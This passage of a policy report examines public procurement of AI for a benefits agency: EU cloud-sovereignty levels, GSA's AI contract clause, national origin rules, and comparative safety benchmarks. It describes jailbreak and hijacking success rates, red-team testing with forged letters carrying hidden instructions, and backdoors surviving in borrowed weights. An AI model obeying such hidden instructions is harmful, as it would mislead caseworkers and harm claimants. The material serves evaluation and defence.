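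Even a quick agreement would leave buyers some time. Most of the rules would apply a year after the law enters into force, member states would have that same year to complete their first risk assessments, and agencies that had to change services would get up to 12 months more. In its budget plan, the Commission expects a start-up period from 2028 to 2030. A five-year contract signed now could well still be running when the new rules apply, so the benefits agency should ask each bidder which level it expects to reach and who would pay for a move if it falls short.

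### Too strict or too weak?

American technology companies are among the main critics of CADA's strictness. Peters (2026) calls the proposal discriminatory in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, a statement for the trade association CCIA. CCIA's members include Amazon and Google, which would lose business, but their objection has some basis because levels 3 and 4 could exclude the most capable model.

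Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, warns that providers won't know which level they need until governments finish their risk assessments, and that public bodies may put off moving to the cloud in the meantime. An agency that waits may stay on an old server with poor security, which helps neither sovereignty nor safety.

Open Future makes the opposite complaint, that CADA is more likely to preserve Europe's dependence than to reduce it. It points out that level 2 leaves room for "sovereign cloud" services involving American companies, that level 3 has its exception, and that the assessment doesn't cover hardware. Précsényi, an executive at the software company Elastic, thinks in *Europe's Cloud and AI Development Act* that success may depend on whether Europe can build the conditions to support the framework.

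The two complaints largely concern different levels. Levels 1 and 2 would leave much of the current market in place, while levels 3 and 4 would remove most of the foreign-controlled part. How restrictive CADA is therefore depends on how many activities governments put at level 3 or above. The German association Bitkom takes a sensible middle position in *Cloud AI Development Act*, calling for levels that reflect the sensitivity of each use, criteria that outsiders can verify, and openness to trusted partners.

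Open Future is right that level 2 doesn't end dependence, but an agency may not need to end it. If a foreign-owned provider can prove that its parent company can't read claims or stop payments, the agency has dealt with the two dangers that ownership creates for this purchase. The argument for level 3 is strongest where disclosure would do permanent harm, as with files on exiled dissidents, and the agency doesn't trust the provider's proof.

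### The three bidders at each level

In this example, Bidders B and C have European owners and staff, rent machines from a European cloud, and can each pass the security checks.

| Union assurance level | Bidder A: foreign model and cloud | Bidder B: domestic model | Bidder C: domestic operator, foreign open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| 2 | Doubtful: must prove that foreign orders can't reach the data or stop the service | Remains | Remains |
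| 3 | Excluded unless its home country becomes associated | Remains | Remains |
| 4 | Excluded | Remains only if no foreign company controls its software | Doubtful: a foreign developer made the model |

C's position at level 4 depends on whether a model counts as software. CADA borrows its definition from an EU cybersecurity law, which defines software as computer code, and a model's parameters are not obviously code. Even if they count as software, C could argue that the developer has no control over a copy that C maintains itself. An auditor might reply that C relies on the developer for every major improvement.

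The agency can estimate how many more wrongly suggested refusals claimants would face at each level. On the earlier figures, A would wrongly suggest 3,000 refusals a year and B 5,000. Suppose C would wrongly suggest 4,000. If level 3 excludes A, the best remaining system is C, which would make 1,000 more mistakes a year than A. If level 4 also excludes C, only B is left, and it would make 1,000 more than C. The agency should send those figures to the ministry before it fixes the level, so A has to be tested while it is still eligible.

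The agency might also get A's accuracy at level 3 if A's developer licensed the model to a European-controlled operator, much as Google supplies software to S3NS. The agency would have to test that version separately, since the operator might receive new models later or run them with different safeguards. The developer would also have to trust the operator with a copy of its most valuable product, and the American government might have to permit the export.

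## Requiring a domestic product or supplier

Bidder C is a domestic company with European owners, but it sells a foreign model. A government that wants the model itself to be domestic needs a rule about the model's origin. The United States has tried to write such a rule for AI. The first draft was close to a complete ban on foreign AI, but after two revisions, the version now in force is much milder.

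### From an American preference to an American-only rule

The US preference for AI "developed and produced in the United States" comes from M-25-22, the OMB memorandum on buying AI. The memorandum doesn't explain how to tell whether a system qualifies, or how much more an agency should pay for one that does. The Buy American Act, the general law on domestic goods, doesn't supply these rules because it exempts commercial information technology.

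The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts from which other federal agencies can order. In March 2026 it published a draft clause for these contracts, 552.239-7001, titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause would replace the preference for American AI with a requirement that contractors use "only American AI Systems", and would ban any AI component that a non-US entity had manufactured, developed or controlled.

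The draft did not define "component." TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most advanced AI chips, so a strict reading could have disqualified almost every American system. The ban would also have excluded companies such as France's Mistral, even though the GPA obliges the United States to treat French suppliers like its own in many federal purchases.

The same draft set a much weaker standard for whether the AI worked, requiring contractors only to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a system was truthful, admitted uncertainty and stayed politically neutral. A single foreign component would have broken the contract, but frequent false answers would not have if the contractor had tried hard enough to prevent them. Some of this difference makes sense, since a company can choose its parts but can't promise that a language model will always be right. But GSA could have set a maximum error rate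 on a fixed test, which a company can also check.

Another paragraph of the clause could have made systems less safe. It would have barred AI systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", although it didn't require anyone to retrain a model. The law firm Burr & Forman's alert *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes a growing tension between AI companies that restrict how customers use their products and a government that expects to use them for any lawful purpose. The government can fairly complain if a supplier can veto lawful public work, but some refusals protect the public. For example, the benefits assistant might decline to suggest a decision when half of a medical letter is illegible. If it did so because of the supplier's policy, the clause might have required it to guess.

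GSA gave agencies strong rights to check what they bought. Agencies could run automated tests on the working system at any time and keep their test questions secret from the contractor. Contractors had to report security incidents within 72 hours, send daily updates and keep the logs for 90 days. They also had to report, within seven days, any change that made outputs more biased or less truthful, or that weakened the safeguards. A buyer in any country could copy these provisions, whatever its policy on foreign AI.

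### What GSA kept and what it dropped

Industry objected, and in June GSA published a second draft. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the draft replaced the American-only rule with a duty to "maximize the use of" large language models that meet US criteria. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes the criteria. A company incorporated in the United States must develop, manage and operate the model. Foreign governments must not be able to compel disclosure of government data, and no entity controlled by an "adversary" government, such as China's or Russia's, may develop or operate the core model. Incidental foreign parts, such as open-source code and published research, are allowed if they create no security risk or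 foreign control.

The criterion on compulsion describes a danger, and the benefits agency could use a similar one. The criterion on incorporation is cruder. A British developer's model would fail it even if the developer gave a copy to an American operator and so held no American data for a British court to demand.

The June draft was stricter on truthfulness than the first. It dropped the phrase "commercial efforts", so contractors had to ensure that their systems followed the principles. It kept the testing rights and the 72-hour deadline for incidents.

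Lawyers disagree about whether GSA's revised clause kept the ban on refusals. Letson and colleagues list it among the provisions that survived, but Pullin and colleagues report that GSA removed it, as does the law firm Wiley in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). The licence terms set out in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* don't include the ban, so GSA very probably removed it.

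Venable also describes a provision that would have made a model's origin hard to check. Contractors would have had 120 days from starting work to disclose which models they were using, unless the contract set another date. An agency could therefore have gone about four months without knowing which model to test or where it came from.

GSA announced the final clause on 28 September 2026, and it has been in effect since 19 October, according to the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Government Contracts. The clause is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's ordinary regulation that remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent through formal rulemaking. GSA planned to add the clause to its largest set of contracts in November, Wiley reports in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

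| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Only American AI, with no foreign components | Maximise use of US-controlled models; incidental foreign components allowed | Rules on origin and foreign control remain, with relief for fully open models and open-source components |
| Truthfulness | "Commercial efforts" | Contractor must ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Government tests | At any time, with secret benchmarks | Same, but GSA must explain itself if it penalises a contractor for bias | Right to run automated tests remains |
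| Changes that make the system worse | Notice within seven days | Notice within seven days | Notice within seven days |

GSA's final clause normally requires contractors to pass its duties down to their subcontractors. They don't have to pass down the rules on origin and foreign control for a "fully open" model, whose developer has published its architecture, weights, code and training data. Models that are only open-weight don't get this exception (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA therefore trusts a foreign model more if outsiders can inspect how its developer made it. Such openness is a better guide to hidden manipulation than the developer's nationality, but few developers publish that much, and a public dataset is still too large for anyone to read.

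PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, objected that the June draft placed unworkable duties on developers of open-weight models. A developer who posts a model online may not know that a contractor is using it. Nvidia argued that duties should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA partly agreed. The final clause counts a firm as a subcontractor only if it handles government data, so a developer that only publishes weights probably falls outside the definition. The contractor would still be responsible for the model.

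The final clause gives agencies a right to test but sets no pass mark, and an agency that never tests gains little from it. It also lets the government look for "unsolicited ideological content". Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what that phrase means. Suppliers will find it hard to build a system that passes such a vaguely defined test. For the benefits agency, the difference in wrong refusals between groups of claimants would be a much clearer measure of bias.

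### India, Saudi Arabia and South Korea

India's Public Procurement (Preference to Make in India) Order of 2017 defines local content as the share of a product's price that remains after subtracting the value of anything imported. Suppliers with at least 50% local content are Class I, those with at least 20% are Class II, and the rest are non-local. If a ministry finds enough capacity and competition among domestic suppliers of a product, only Class I suppliers may bid to supply it. Non-local suppliers normally cannot bid for contracts worth less than 2 billion rupees.

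In many other purchases, a Class I supplier within 20% of the lowest bid can win some or all of the contract by matching the lowest price, so the buyer pays nothing extra. However, the supplier does not have to match the lowest bidder's error rate, so the buyer still needs to set a maximum.

The formula can give strange results for AI. Suppose the benefits agency applied it to two €10 million bids, each including servers. Bidder B trained its own model, and its bid includes €6 million of imported chips, so its local content is 40% and it falls into Class II. Bidder C's bid includes €3 million of imported chips and a foreign model that C downloaded for free, so its local content is 70% and it falls into Class I. The company with the domestic model is rated as less local because the foreign model has no price. Indian ministries can prescribe a different calculation, and a 2018 order on cybersecurity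 products used a different test, based on who owns the intellectual property and receives the income from it, which would suit AI better.

Since January 2024, Saudi Arabia's public bodies have generally been unable to contract with multinational companies that have their regional headquarters in another country. There are exceptions for contracts up to 1 million riyals (about $270,000) and for some bids in open tenders. One exception lets a company without a Saudi headquarters win if its bid is technically the best and at least 25% cheaper than the next best. Under that exception, a foreign company with a much safer product would still have to meet the price condition.

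The rule brings well-paid jobs to Riyadh and gives ministries senior managers they can summon when something goes wrong. But it does nothing about foreign control, because an American company with a regional headquarters in Riyadh can sell a model it trained in Virginia and still has to obey American courts. Neither India nor Saudi Arabia has joined the GPA, so both are freer to use such rules than the benefits agency's government is.

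South Korea funds domestic models directly. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build national models and gave them chips, data and money, with regular evaluations to eliminate the weaker teams. The ministry wanted models that reached at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Unlike a purchasing preference, the programme allows a team to fail without benefit claimants losing money they need for rent. But the ministry also required the models to be independent of foreign ones, and within five months South Koreans were arguing about what counted as independent.

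### What counts as "from scratch"

A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random weights and adjusts them over trillions of words. Fine-tuning is far cheaper because the developer starts with somebody else's finished weights and adjusts them only a little. The architecture is the plan for how the weights fit together. Developers routinely borrow published architectures, which doesn't transfer the original model's behaviour.

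On 1 January 2026 the head of Sionic AI, a Korean company outside the programme, accused one of the five teams, Upstage, of deriving its model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu. His evidence was a close match between some of the two models' weights. At a public session the next day, Upstage showed its training logs and copies of the model saved at different stages of training. It explained that the matching weights were a tiny fraction of the total and came from a type of layer that is often similar in unrelated models. The accuser later apologised.

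Another team, Naver Cloud, used weights from Alibaba's Qwen model in its vision encoder, the part of its model that turned pictures into numbers. Naver argued that the encoder was a standard part and that it had built the core of the model itself. The ministry disagreed, saying that teams could use open-source designs but had to reset the weights and train them again. On 15 January it eliminated Naver, although the team's scores were high enough to reach the next round.

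The ministry's line is reasonable for a programme meant to teach Korean companies how to build models. It also has some security value, because a hidden trigger can survive in borrowed weights but not in a borrowed design. If the benefits assistant read scanned medical letters through an imported encoder, a flaw in that encoder could change the input to the language model. But a new domestic encoder could misread more letters than the imported one. An agency that cares about claimants would want to test both on its own scans before requiring the domestic one.

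Upstage settled the dispute with its training records. Someone with only the finished model can find suspicious similarities to another model but often can't prove where they came from. A buyer who wants to enforce an origin rule therefore needs access to the supplier's training records, which suppliers of closed models will be reluctant to give.

Borrowed weights are one difficulty. National models also run mostly on foreign-designed chips and depend on open-source libraries such as PyTorch, which began at the American company Meta and has contributors worldwide. The rules treat these cases very differently. Here, "home" means the country that wrote the rule.

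| System | GSA's March draft | GSA's June draft | India's formula | South Korea's programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at home on imported chips | Banned if a chip counts as an AI component | Allowed | Local content falls with the cost of the chips | Qualifies |
| Fine-tuned at home from foreign open weights | Banned | Fails the preference if the base model comes from an adversary country; otherwise doubtful | Free weights don't reduce local content | Fails |
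| Trained at home with worldwide open-source libraries | Banned on a literal reading | Allowed if the libraries bring no security risk or foreign control | Free libraries don't reduce local content | Qualifies |

Each of these answers is reasonable, because the rules serve different aims. India's formula keeps spending in the country, and South Korea's test builds skills. A buyer worried about hidden manipulation should care most about the weights and who can change them. A buyer worried about a trade embargo should look first at the chips, because keeping a deployed model running depends more on spare parts than on its developer. If a tender requires only a "domestic model", bidders can choose whichever definition favours them.

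### Banning a named supplier

Several governments have restricted DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, without adopting a general preference for domestic AI. In February 2025, Australia ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products from government systems and devices because of the security risk. A few days earlier, Taiwan had told its public bodies not to use them. South Korean ministries also blocked the service in February, and the country's privacy regulator had new downloads of the app suspended after finding that it sent user data to a company linked to ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Downloads resumed in April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy.

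Unlike GSA's March draft, each of these measures bans one supplier based on evidence about that supplier. This matters for safety because others can examine the evidence and the supplier can sometimes fix the problem. Such a ban leaves every other foreign bid in the competition. Because it gives domestic companies no points for jobs or research, it is also much easier to defend as a security measure.

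A ban that names one supplier doesn't cover a less famous rival with the same faults. Its scope can also be unclear, because a supplier like DeepSeek offers an app, an online service and open weights. The app sends what users type to servers in China, but an agency that runs the weights on its own isolated machines sends nothing. When the Czech cybersecurity agency warned against DeepSeek's products in July 2025, it sensibly made an exception for open models that run locally without contacting the company's servers.

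The exception removes the danger of data leaving, but the weights could still contain something harmful, such as the tendency to write insecure code that CrowdStrike reported. Developers have also built new models from DeepSeek's weights and released them under other names. A government that fears the weights themselves also has to ban models derived from them, and will need training records like those Upstage produced.

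### Is origin a cheap signal of risk?

Officials understandably like origin rules, because looking up a company's address takes a minute. Testing an AI system takes experts and time, and will probably miss a well-designed backdoor trigger anyway. If systems from certain countries are more dangerous on average, an origin rule lets a small agency avoid much of the danger with almost no effort.

There is evidence that suppliers from some countries pose a higher risk. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and in US government tests in 2025, DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than American ones. An agency should take this evidence into account, but it concerns only one country and one developer. It doesn't show that a French model is dangerous to an American buyer, or that a domestic model is safe.

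Even when origin predicts risk, it is a poor way to judge individual bids. Suppose there are 20 systems, 12 foreign and 8 domestic, and that half of the foreign ones and a quarter of the domestic ones would fail a proper safety test. A domestic-only rule would exclude six unsafe systems, but also six safe ones. Two of the remaining eight would be unsafe, so an agency that picked one at random would have a one-in-four chance of choosing an unsafe one. If the agency instead tested all 20, and the tests worked, it could choose from 12 safe systems.

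Domestic origin is also harder to establish than it looks. A company's place of incorporation is easy to find, but it wouldn't have revealed the Chinese encoder in Naver's model. Tracing where a model's weights came from is much more informative but takes far more work. Letson and colleagues warned that under the June draft, contractors with any non-US components would need to carry out and document a risk assessment.

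Origin can also change during the contract, which a check on the day of the award would miss. A domestic start-up may be bought by a foreign company a year in, or may replace its own model with a fine-tuned foreign one. GSA asked for comments on a version of this problem, in which foreign owners covertly change a model "without changing the contracting entity".

Still, the information is worth having, because it helps an agency decide what to test. The benefits agency could ask every bidder, including the domestic ones, to:

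1. name every model in the system, including encoders and any model it fine-tuned, and say who developed each one;
2. state which weights it trained from random starting values, and show the training records if the agency asks;
3. list everyone who can change the system after delivery; and
4. give 30 days' notice of any change to these answers or to its ownership.

The agency would ask for the first three answers with the bid, while it can still act on them. If an answer showed a foreign origin, the agency would run extra tests instead of excluding the bid. For example, if Bidder C's base model came from China, the agency could submit pairs of claims that are identical except that one claimant was born in Tibet, and compare the suggestions. If Bidder B had fine-tuned the same base model, it would face the same tests, whether or not its product counted as domestic.

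## Testing domestic and foreign models to the same standard

An agency has to test domestic models as well as foreign ones, because checking a model's origin doesn't establish whether it works. Researchers have compared many national models with the leading American and Chinese ones. The leading models usually perform better, but the margin depends heavily on the task, and none of these comparisons included deciding benefits claims.

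### Accuracy on national knowledge

Governments often back a national model because they believe it will understand the country best. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested that belief on ten models, most of them from 2024, in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*. For each of six languages, they collected 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions from sources such as naturalisation tests, school exams and civil-service exams, then averaged each model's accuracy over five runs.

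| Language | National or regional model | Its accuracy | GPT-4o (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 72% | 88% |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 46% | 73% |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61% | 95% |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95% | 98% |
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85% | 82% |

Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o in its own language, and the test had so few questions that the lead could be due to chance. The Thai and Nordic models were at a disadvantage because they are very small. But they also scored slightly below Llama3-8B, the American model their developers had started from, so further training on local text had not helped on this test. HyperClovaX is better evidence for local training. In Korean, it scored below GPT-4o but more than 14 points above the large French and Chinese models.

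### Resistance to misuse

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 10 leading models and 27 local ones. For each of ten countries, it has 450 jailbreak prompts in the national language, many about local crimes such as fraud involving South Korean housing deposits. It also has 100 everyday requests per country, each containing a hidden cultural mistake. For example, someone might plan to thank a French host with chrysanthemums, which signify death in France. The leading models were tested on all ten countries, and each local model was tested on its own.

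| Model | Country | Gave harmful help when attacked | Noticed the cultural mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | 5.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | China | 18.1% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | 43.4% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | US | 47.1% | 64.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 92.0% | 11.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 98.8% | 13.8% |

A model's nationality is a poor guide to its performance on safety tests. Attack success rates for the best and worst American models differ by about 89 percentage points, and a Chinese model resisted attacks better than GPT-5.4. Being French gave Mistral no advantage on the French tests, where 98% of attacks on it succeeded and it detected 11% of the mistakes. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 3% and 72%.

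The 27 local models included LG's EXAONE from South Korea, Rakuten AI 3.0 from Japan and Sarvam-105B from India. Most noticed fewer than 15% of the cultural mistakes. Some seemed to resist attacks well, but only because they gave irrelevant or incoherent replies, so a buyer who looked only at the attack score could mistake their incompetence for safety. The French CroissantLLM, for instance, gave harmful help only 8% of the time but scored close to random guessing on a general knowledge test.

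The comparison was not perfectly fair. Choi and colleagues kept only attacks that had already worked on older models from OpenAI or Google, which may have made those companies' newer models look worse. They ran the Indonesian models in compressed form on ordinary processors. CroissantLLM's memory was too small for 96 of the prompts. These problems could have changed individual scores, but hardly enough to explain Mistral's 98.8%.

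Adapting a model to a country can also weaken its safeguards. Chae and colleagues sent 750 jailbreak prompts to each of several small models. Of these prompts, 15.6% succeeded against Llama3-8B, and two to three times as many succeeded against the Thai and Nordic models built on it. Bidder C, which adapts a foreign model, could have the same problem without knowing it, because the original developer's test results no longer describe the model C is selling.

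More recent work suggests that developers can fix this. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that attacks in Albanian succeeded 12.4% of the time against the first 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, an openly documented Swiss model, and 1.7% of the time against version 1.5. The rate was 4.0% for the much larger Llama-70B and 0.3% for the Chinese Qwen-27B. Arabic models vary just as much. In *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (2026), 58% of answers from the Saudi model ALLaM were safe, compared with 54% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Jais, from the United Arab Emirates, gave safe answers to only 26% of plainly harmful requests, while Arabic models from Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral did worst on questions about illegal weapons.

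Most of these tests concern a user who wants help with something harmful, but a caseworker is unlikely to ask the benefits assistant how to build a gun. The agency should worry more about hijacking, which none of the studies above tested for. In hijacking, the system follows instructions hidden in a document, such as a forged medical letter.

### American tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has tested how easily Chinese and American models can be hijacked. Its first comparison, reported in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's instructions than the leading American models. With a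 common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American ones.

In spring 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software, science, reasoning and mathematics (CAISI, 2026). It found the model about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas the gap was about two months by DeepSeek's own figures. The difference came mostly from unfamiliar tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even by accident, so an agency should give little weight to the scores that vendors advertise.

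The next major Chinese model did much better on security. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the public hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. The model also resisted attacks tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as closed American ones. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and refused none of the ten tasks that involved building software exploits. An agency that used the 2025 results to rule out every Chinese model as easy to hijack would have been relying on outdated evidence within a year.

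CAISI is not a neutral evaluator, because it sits in the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology, and studies Chinese models under instructions in a presidential plan. In NIST's announcement of the 2025 results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests covered only one foreign company and didn't establish either claim.

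National interest can also influence what an evaluator measures. CAISI counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as American ones. That is useful, but a European buyer might also want to know how often American models repeat misleading US government narratives.

Test results also depend on how each model is configured. For the GLM-5.2 security tests, CAISI ran the American models with their developers' extra filters on and the Chinese models without added filters. Buyers would probably receive the models this way, but the tests compare a filtered service with a model alone. Bidder C could add its own filters. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with the developers' extra filters off, which ordinary customers can't buy.

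Even so, these evaluations deserve considerable trust. CAISI chose its benchmarks for V4 before seeing the results and checked its setup by reproducing some of the developer's scores. It has also published findings that don't suit its government. In 2025 it found DeepSeek more expensive to use than a comparable American model, but in 2026 it reported that V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks.

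Other governments have also tested Chinese models. Britain's AI Security Institute worked with CAISI on what CAISI describes as a preliminary test of the Chinese model Kimi K3. K3 scored 32.2% on hacking tasks, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3, a later Chinese model, was more than twice as good at writing attack code as its predecessor (日本時事新聞, 2026, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*). Both countries are American allies, so their involvement provides only a partial check.

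Estimates of the overall gap vary with who makes them and how. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* takes its four-month figure from Mozilla, which promotes open software. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the difference at around 3 percent. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth in the world in October 2026, three points behind the best American model. These figures use different models, dates and units, so they may not conflict. A benefits agency doesn't need to resolve the differences, because none of these tests include the benefit claims it handles.

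### Political and cultural bias

Models seem to reflect the values of the country where they were developed. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found this pattern when comparing American and Chinese models, and changing the language of the question generally made no significant difference. A Norwegian agency using either would therefore get answers that reflect foreign assumptions, even when it asks in Norwegian.

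The language of a question sometimes affects how models answer on politics. In one of CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading party lines in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in each language. GPT-5.2 gave ten acceptable answers in both, while DeepSeek gave five in Chinese and one in English. Some models from outside China also scored poorly. France's Mistral Large 3 gave four acceptable answers in Chinese and three in English, and America's Grok 3 gave five and six. With only ten questions, one answer changes a score by ten percentage points, so only the large differences mean much.

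None of this measures the bias that would matter most to a claimant, which is whether the system wrongly refuses people like them more often than others. A model could treat every claimant alike or misread payslips from cleaning companies, whether it gives balanced answers about Taiwan or repeats propaganda.

### The case for local models

Local models do best when tests use local material and the competing models are of similar size. *MSQA* (2026) used questions written by people in each country rather than translated from English. CroissantLLM answered 13.1% of the French questions correctly, compared with 3.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3 of the same size. French training data clearly helped, but 13.1% is still too low to justify buying the model.

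More useful models show a similar pattern. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that its 8-billion-parameter version trails Qwen3.5-9B by 13 points on English knowledge tests but by only two or three on multilingual and cultural ones. Its developers also focused on translation into Swiss German and Romansh, which a company in California has little commercial reason to do. In Germany, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) introduces Soofi S, which scored 85.3 on a set of German benchmarks, compared with 84.3 for France's Ministral 3 14B and 85.1 for Google's Gemma 3 27B under identical settings. These results come from the models' own developers, and Soofi S leads Gemma by only 0.2 points. But they show that a publicly minded project can match good foreign open-weight models in its own language.

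Some popular tests may also understate what local models can do. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) examined about 80 models and found that they generally perform better in English, but nearly all have better access to facts about a place when they answer in its language. A test that translates questions into English would miss this. *Typhoon-S* (2026) describes a Thai model that did well on local-language tasks. Its developers suspect that translated benchmarks favoured the foreign model they compared it with.

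That Thai model is an adaptation of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which Thai developers trained on another 64 billion tokens (fragments of words) of Thai text. Bidder C, like Bidder B, could therefore benefit from local data. Bidder A could also look up national law and guidance, but *MSQA* found that general web search did not consistently close the gap in cultural knowledge. It recommends connecting models to authoritative sources in the local language.

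By contrast, Choi and colleagues found that several large local models still missed most cultural mistakes. The evidence supports giving local models a fair chance in the agency's test without assuming that they will win.

### The buyer's own task

A gap on general benchmarks can shrink, vanish or reverse on a narrow task. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports on models with under a billion parameters that were trained to pick out relationships in text, such as who works for whom. They rivalled GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were given instructions but no examples. The large models might have done better with examples, but the result is encouraging for a small domestic firm that specialises. Reading an employer's name and monthly pay from a payslip is a similar task.

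Other parts of the job look more like the tests on which leading models do well. For example, a claim from someone with two part-time jobs, a new baby and a disputed tenancy requires careful reasoning over several documents. The agency can find out which kind of difficulty causes most of its errors from its own past claims, but not from a leaderboard.

### Designing a fair test

The benefits agency first draws a random sample of past claims that no bidder has seen, in the languages and scan quality that caseworkers handle. The sample includes invalid claims as well as valid ones, because otherwise a system that approved everything would get a perfect score. Two experienced caseworkers decide each claim again without seeing the original decision or each other's, and a third settles disagreements. This takes a lot of staff time, but if the agency used the old decisions as the answer key, it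 would reward systems for copying its past mistakes and prejudices.

The answer key has to follow the law as of a stated date. *Location Not Found* (2026), which tests models on local facts such as tax dates in 49 places, warns that legislation can change the right answer. An agency that reuses its test next year should check the answer key first. It should also hold back some claims to test later versions.

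These claims contain real health records, so the test can breach the confidentiality rule that the contract is supposed to enforce. If Bidder A is allowed to see only claims without names and other identifying details in real use, it should get only those claims in the test. If removing the details makes A less accurate, its score should reflect that.

Every bidder should get the same claims and time limit, and should run the version of its system and the data centre it would use under the contract. Instructions can differ between bidders, because CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on its mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. The agency can give each bidder the same 200 practice claims, let it set up its system, and then allow no more changes.

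The agency also has to decide how to treat a missing answer. A crash should count as an error. Flagging a letter as unreadable is more helpful than guessing, so the agency might allow each system to pass up to 5% of claims to a caseworker without penalty. Any claims passed on beyond that limit would count as errors, because otherwise a bidder could get a low error rate by answering only the easy claims.

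For the attack test, a specialist forges letters with hidden instructions. CAISI's method is a good one to follow. CAISI tried 31 public attacks on each system, used a practice set to pick the best one for each situation, and measured how often that attack worked on new cases. It also ran software that kept inventing attacks against the particular model being tested. The agency should include attacks in minority languages, since safeguards that work in one language may be weaker in another. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports that attacks on Apertus 1.5 succeeded 0.8% of the time in Arabic and 4.3% in Basque.

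A small attack test proves little, even if the model produces no harmful content. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B produced harmful content in none of 73 English attempts, but the true rate could still be as high as 5%. If 300 attacks all failed, the agency could put the upper limit at about 1%, but only for the kinds of attack it had tried.

Finally, the agency publishes its pass marks in the tender documents, before it opens any bids. Officials who already know that the minister's preferred system gets 7% of claims wrong will be tempted to set the limit at 8%. A sensible starting point is the error rate of caseworkers working alone, which the agency can estimate by comparing their original decisions with the new answer key. Suppose this gives a pass mark of at most 5% of claims wrong.

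A small agency may need help testing models. The United States has begun to provide some help centrally, and NIST says CAISI has an agreement with GSA to support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI. A government that sets up such a service should keep it separate from the ministry that promotes domestic industry.

### The three bidders' results

The agency runs 2,000 past claims through each system and counts both wrongly suggested refusals and wrong approvals. The results replace the rates of wrongly suggested refusals assumed in earlier sections.

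| | Wrong suggestions | Error rate | 95% interval | Pass mark of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder A: foreign model and cloud | 60 | 3% | 2.3% to 3.7% | Passes |
| Bidder C: domestic operator, foreign open-weight model | 80 | 4% | 3.1% to 4.9% | Passes |
| Bidder B: domestic model | 140 | 7% | 5.9% to 8.1% | Fails |

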